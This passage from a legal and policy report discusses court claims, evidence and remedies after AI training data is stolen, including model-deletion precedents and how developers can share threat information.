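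Rulings in similar cases suggest which claims may survive. In October 2026 a federal judge in Florida let negligence and implied-contract claims against the education company Kaplan continue, but dismissed the unjust-enrichment claim. The judge also dismissed a claim under California's consumer privacy law because the Californian plaintiff had shown no misuse of the data, as National Law Review's *When Education Customers’ Data Is Exposed, Which Claims Stick?* explains. Perez (2026) reports in *Keesal Young Owes Duty To Safeguard 316K People's Data* that, in the same month, a Californian judge let negligence and privacy claims proceed against a law firm because the plaintiffs' data had apparently reached the dark web. Neither ruling binds the courts hearing the Mercor cases. But Lapsus$ published samples and advertised the data for sale, so at least some contractors may have the kind of evidence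 the Kaplan plaintiff lacked.

### Remedies against a model trained on the data

A court that has to decide whether a rival trained its model on a stolen dataset needs evidence of several separate facts.

| What the developer has to show | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| The data was secret and the developer protected it | Access lists, confidentiality agreements, signed manifests |
| Somebody took it improperly | Read logs, planted tokens, the chain of custody |
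| The rival obtained it and knew, or had reason to know, that it was stolen | Payment records, messages, hiring records |
| The rival trained the model on it | Random canary records; the rival's own training logs and file lists |

Beck Reed Riden argues that the last of these may be impossible to establish without access to the rival's systems, since even the people who build AI models cannot trace an output to its causes. It suggests using circumstantial evidence instead. When the self-driving company WeRide sued a competitor founded by its former chief executive, its expert testified that nobody could have developed the competitor's technology independently in the ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. The court accepted this as grounds for a preliminary order. In another case, Autodesk pointed to bugs in a rival's software that were identical to bugs in its own.

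The argument from speed is weak in AI because every company's models improve quickly. The argument from identical bugs is much stronger, and canary records can serve as the same kind of evidence for training data. Beck Reed Riden's pessimism applies more to stolen source code than to a dataset containing randomly chosen invoice numbers, because an outsider can test for those numbers through the model's ordinary interface. The test's known error rate also helps in US federal court, where a judge may consider it when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. The test cannot show what the rival knew, so the developer still needs the rival's records. By the day it sues, the developer should send the rival a demand to preserve them, naming the training logs, file lists and saved checkpoints it wants.

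If the rival bought the tasks innocently from a dishonest supplier, a letter identifying the stolen data also prevents the rival from claiming ignorance about anything it does with the data afterwards.

If a developer proves that a rival trained a model on its stolen data, the obvious remedy is to make the rival delete the model. A partial precedent is the 2021 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures. But Everalbum agreed to the order, so no judge tested whether the FTC could have imposed it. The case also involved photos from Everalbum's own users,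 not data taken from a competitor, and a company cannot bring a case against a competitor in the FTC's name.

A private company may have a remedy under trade secret law. A US court can order whatever it considers reasonable to prevent further use of a secret, and in exceptional circumstances can let the use continue for a royalty. The text of the EU's trade secrets directive goes further, covering goods that significantly benefit from a stolen secret and letting courts order their destruction. However, it is unsettled whether a model counts as goods, and judges must keep the measure proportionate.

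The main difficulty is keeping the remedy proportionate. Suppose a rival fine-tuned its model on 20,000 reinforcement-learning tasks and stole 2,000 of them, which had cost their owner $1.6 million. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of computing per task, repeating the training on the other 18,000 would cost the rival about $43 million. A judge could reasonably consider an order to do so excessive. The owner would answer that the thief created the expense by mixing the data, and that a smaller penalty would make stealing profitable on average, since most thefts go undetected.

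A judge has several cheaper options. The court could order the rival to return to a checkpoint saved before the model first trained on a stolen task, which would preserve part of the training. It could keep the model off the market for as long as an honest company would have needed to commission similar tasks. It could also order the rival to delete the dataset and pay the cost it avoided, but let it keep the model. Anthropic's settlement with authors was similar, since it required the company to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models. A court has little reason to trust unlearning as a compromise, given the experiments on poisoned data.

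Whatever the remedy, the order should cover models that the rival trained on the first model's answers, or the rival will still benefit from the theft through them. No order can recall weights that the rival has already published.

### Telling other developers

A developer that discovers a theft may have information that its competitors need. Because Mercor reported to each of its customers separately, none could compare its findings with the others'. If one customer had seen its tasks for sale, it could have warned the others to check for theirs. Early warning also helps when a stolen credential gives access to many companies' systems or when several laboratories use the same safety test.

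Companies have serious reasons to wait before warning others. Early findings are often wrong, and a mistaken warning could ruin a supplier. A widely shared warning may reach the intruder, who can then erase evidence. A description of the stolen dataset could also help rivals recognize it at a criminal auction. Lawyers worry that the victims of the theft will quote the warning in court, and that detailed talks between competitors about shared suppliers could break competition law.

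Most of these objections concern the description of the data. A developer can avoid them by first sharing only the technical signs of the attack, such as network addresses, the names of altered software and the times of the intrusion. It can do this within hours, then describe the datasets once it has established the extent of the theft. A stolen safety test is the exception, because recipients need to know which test it is to protect themselves.

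Later, the developer can help others avoid buying the stolen tasks by sharing its MinHash lists, which take up about one megabyte for 2,000 tasks and contain no readable text. A laboratory that receives the lists can check whether a supplier is offering it the same tasks. The developer should leave out the canary records, since a dishonest recipient could use their hashes to find and remove the canaries.

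The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits and from competition law when they exchange signs of an attack for security purposes. Under the Act, those signs include a description of the stolen information. Companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat before sharing. The Act lapsed in autumn 2025 and Congress has since extended it only for months at a time, so a lawyer should check that it is in force before anyone relies on it.

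The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which its members share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement does not cover data suppliers and smaller developers outside the group. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a wider centre for sharing information about threats to AI, modelled on those that banks and power companies already use. Until a developer has joined such a body, it can exchange emergency phone numbers with other customers of its suppliers and agree in advance on what each will pass on. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to work out how to cooperate during the July attack, and with a prior agreement they would have known whom to call on the first day.
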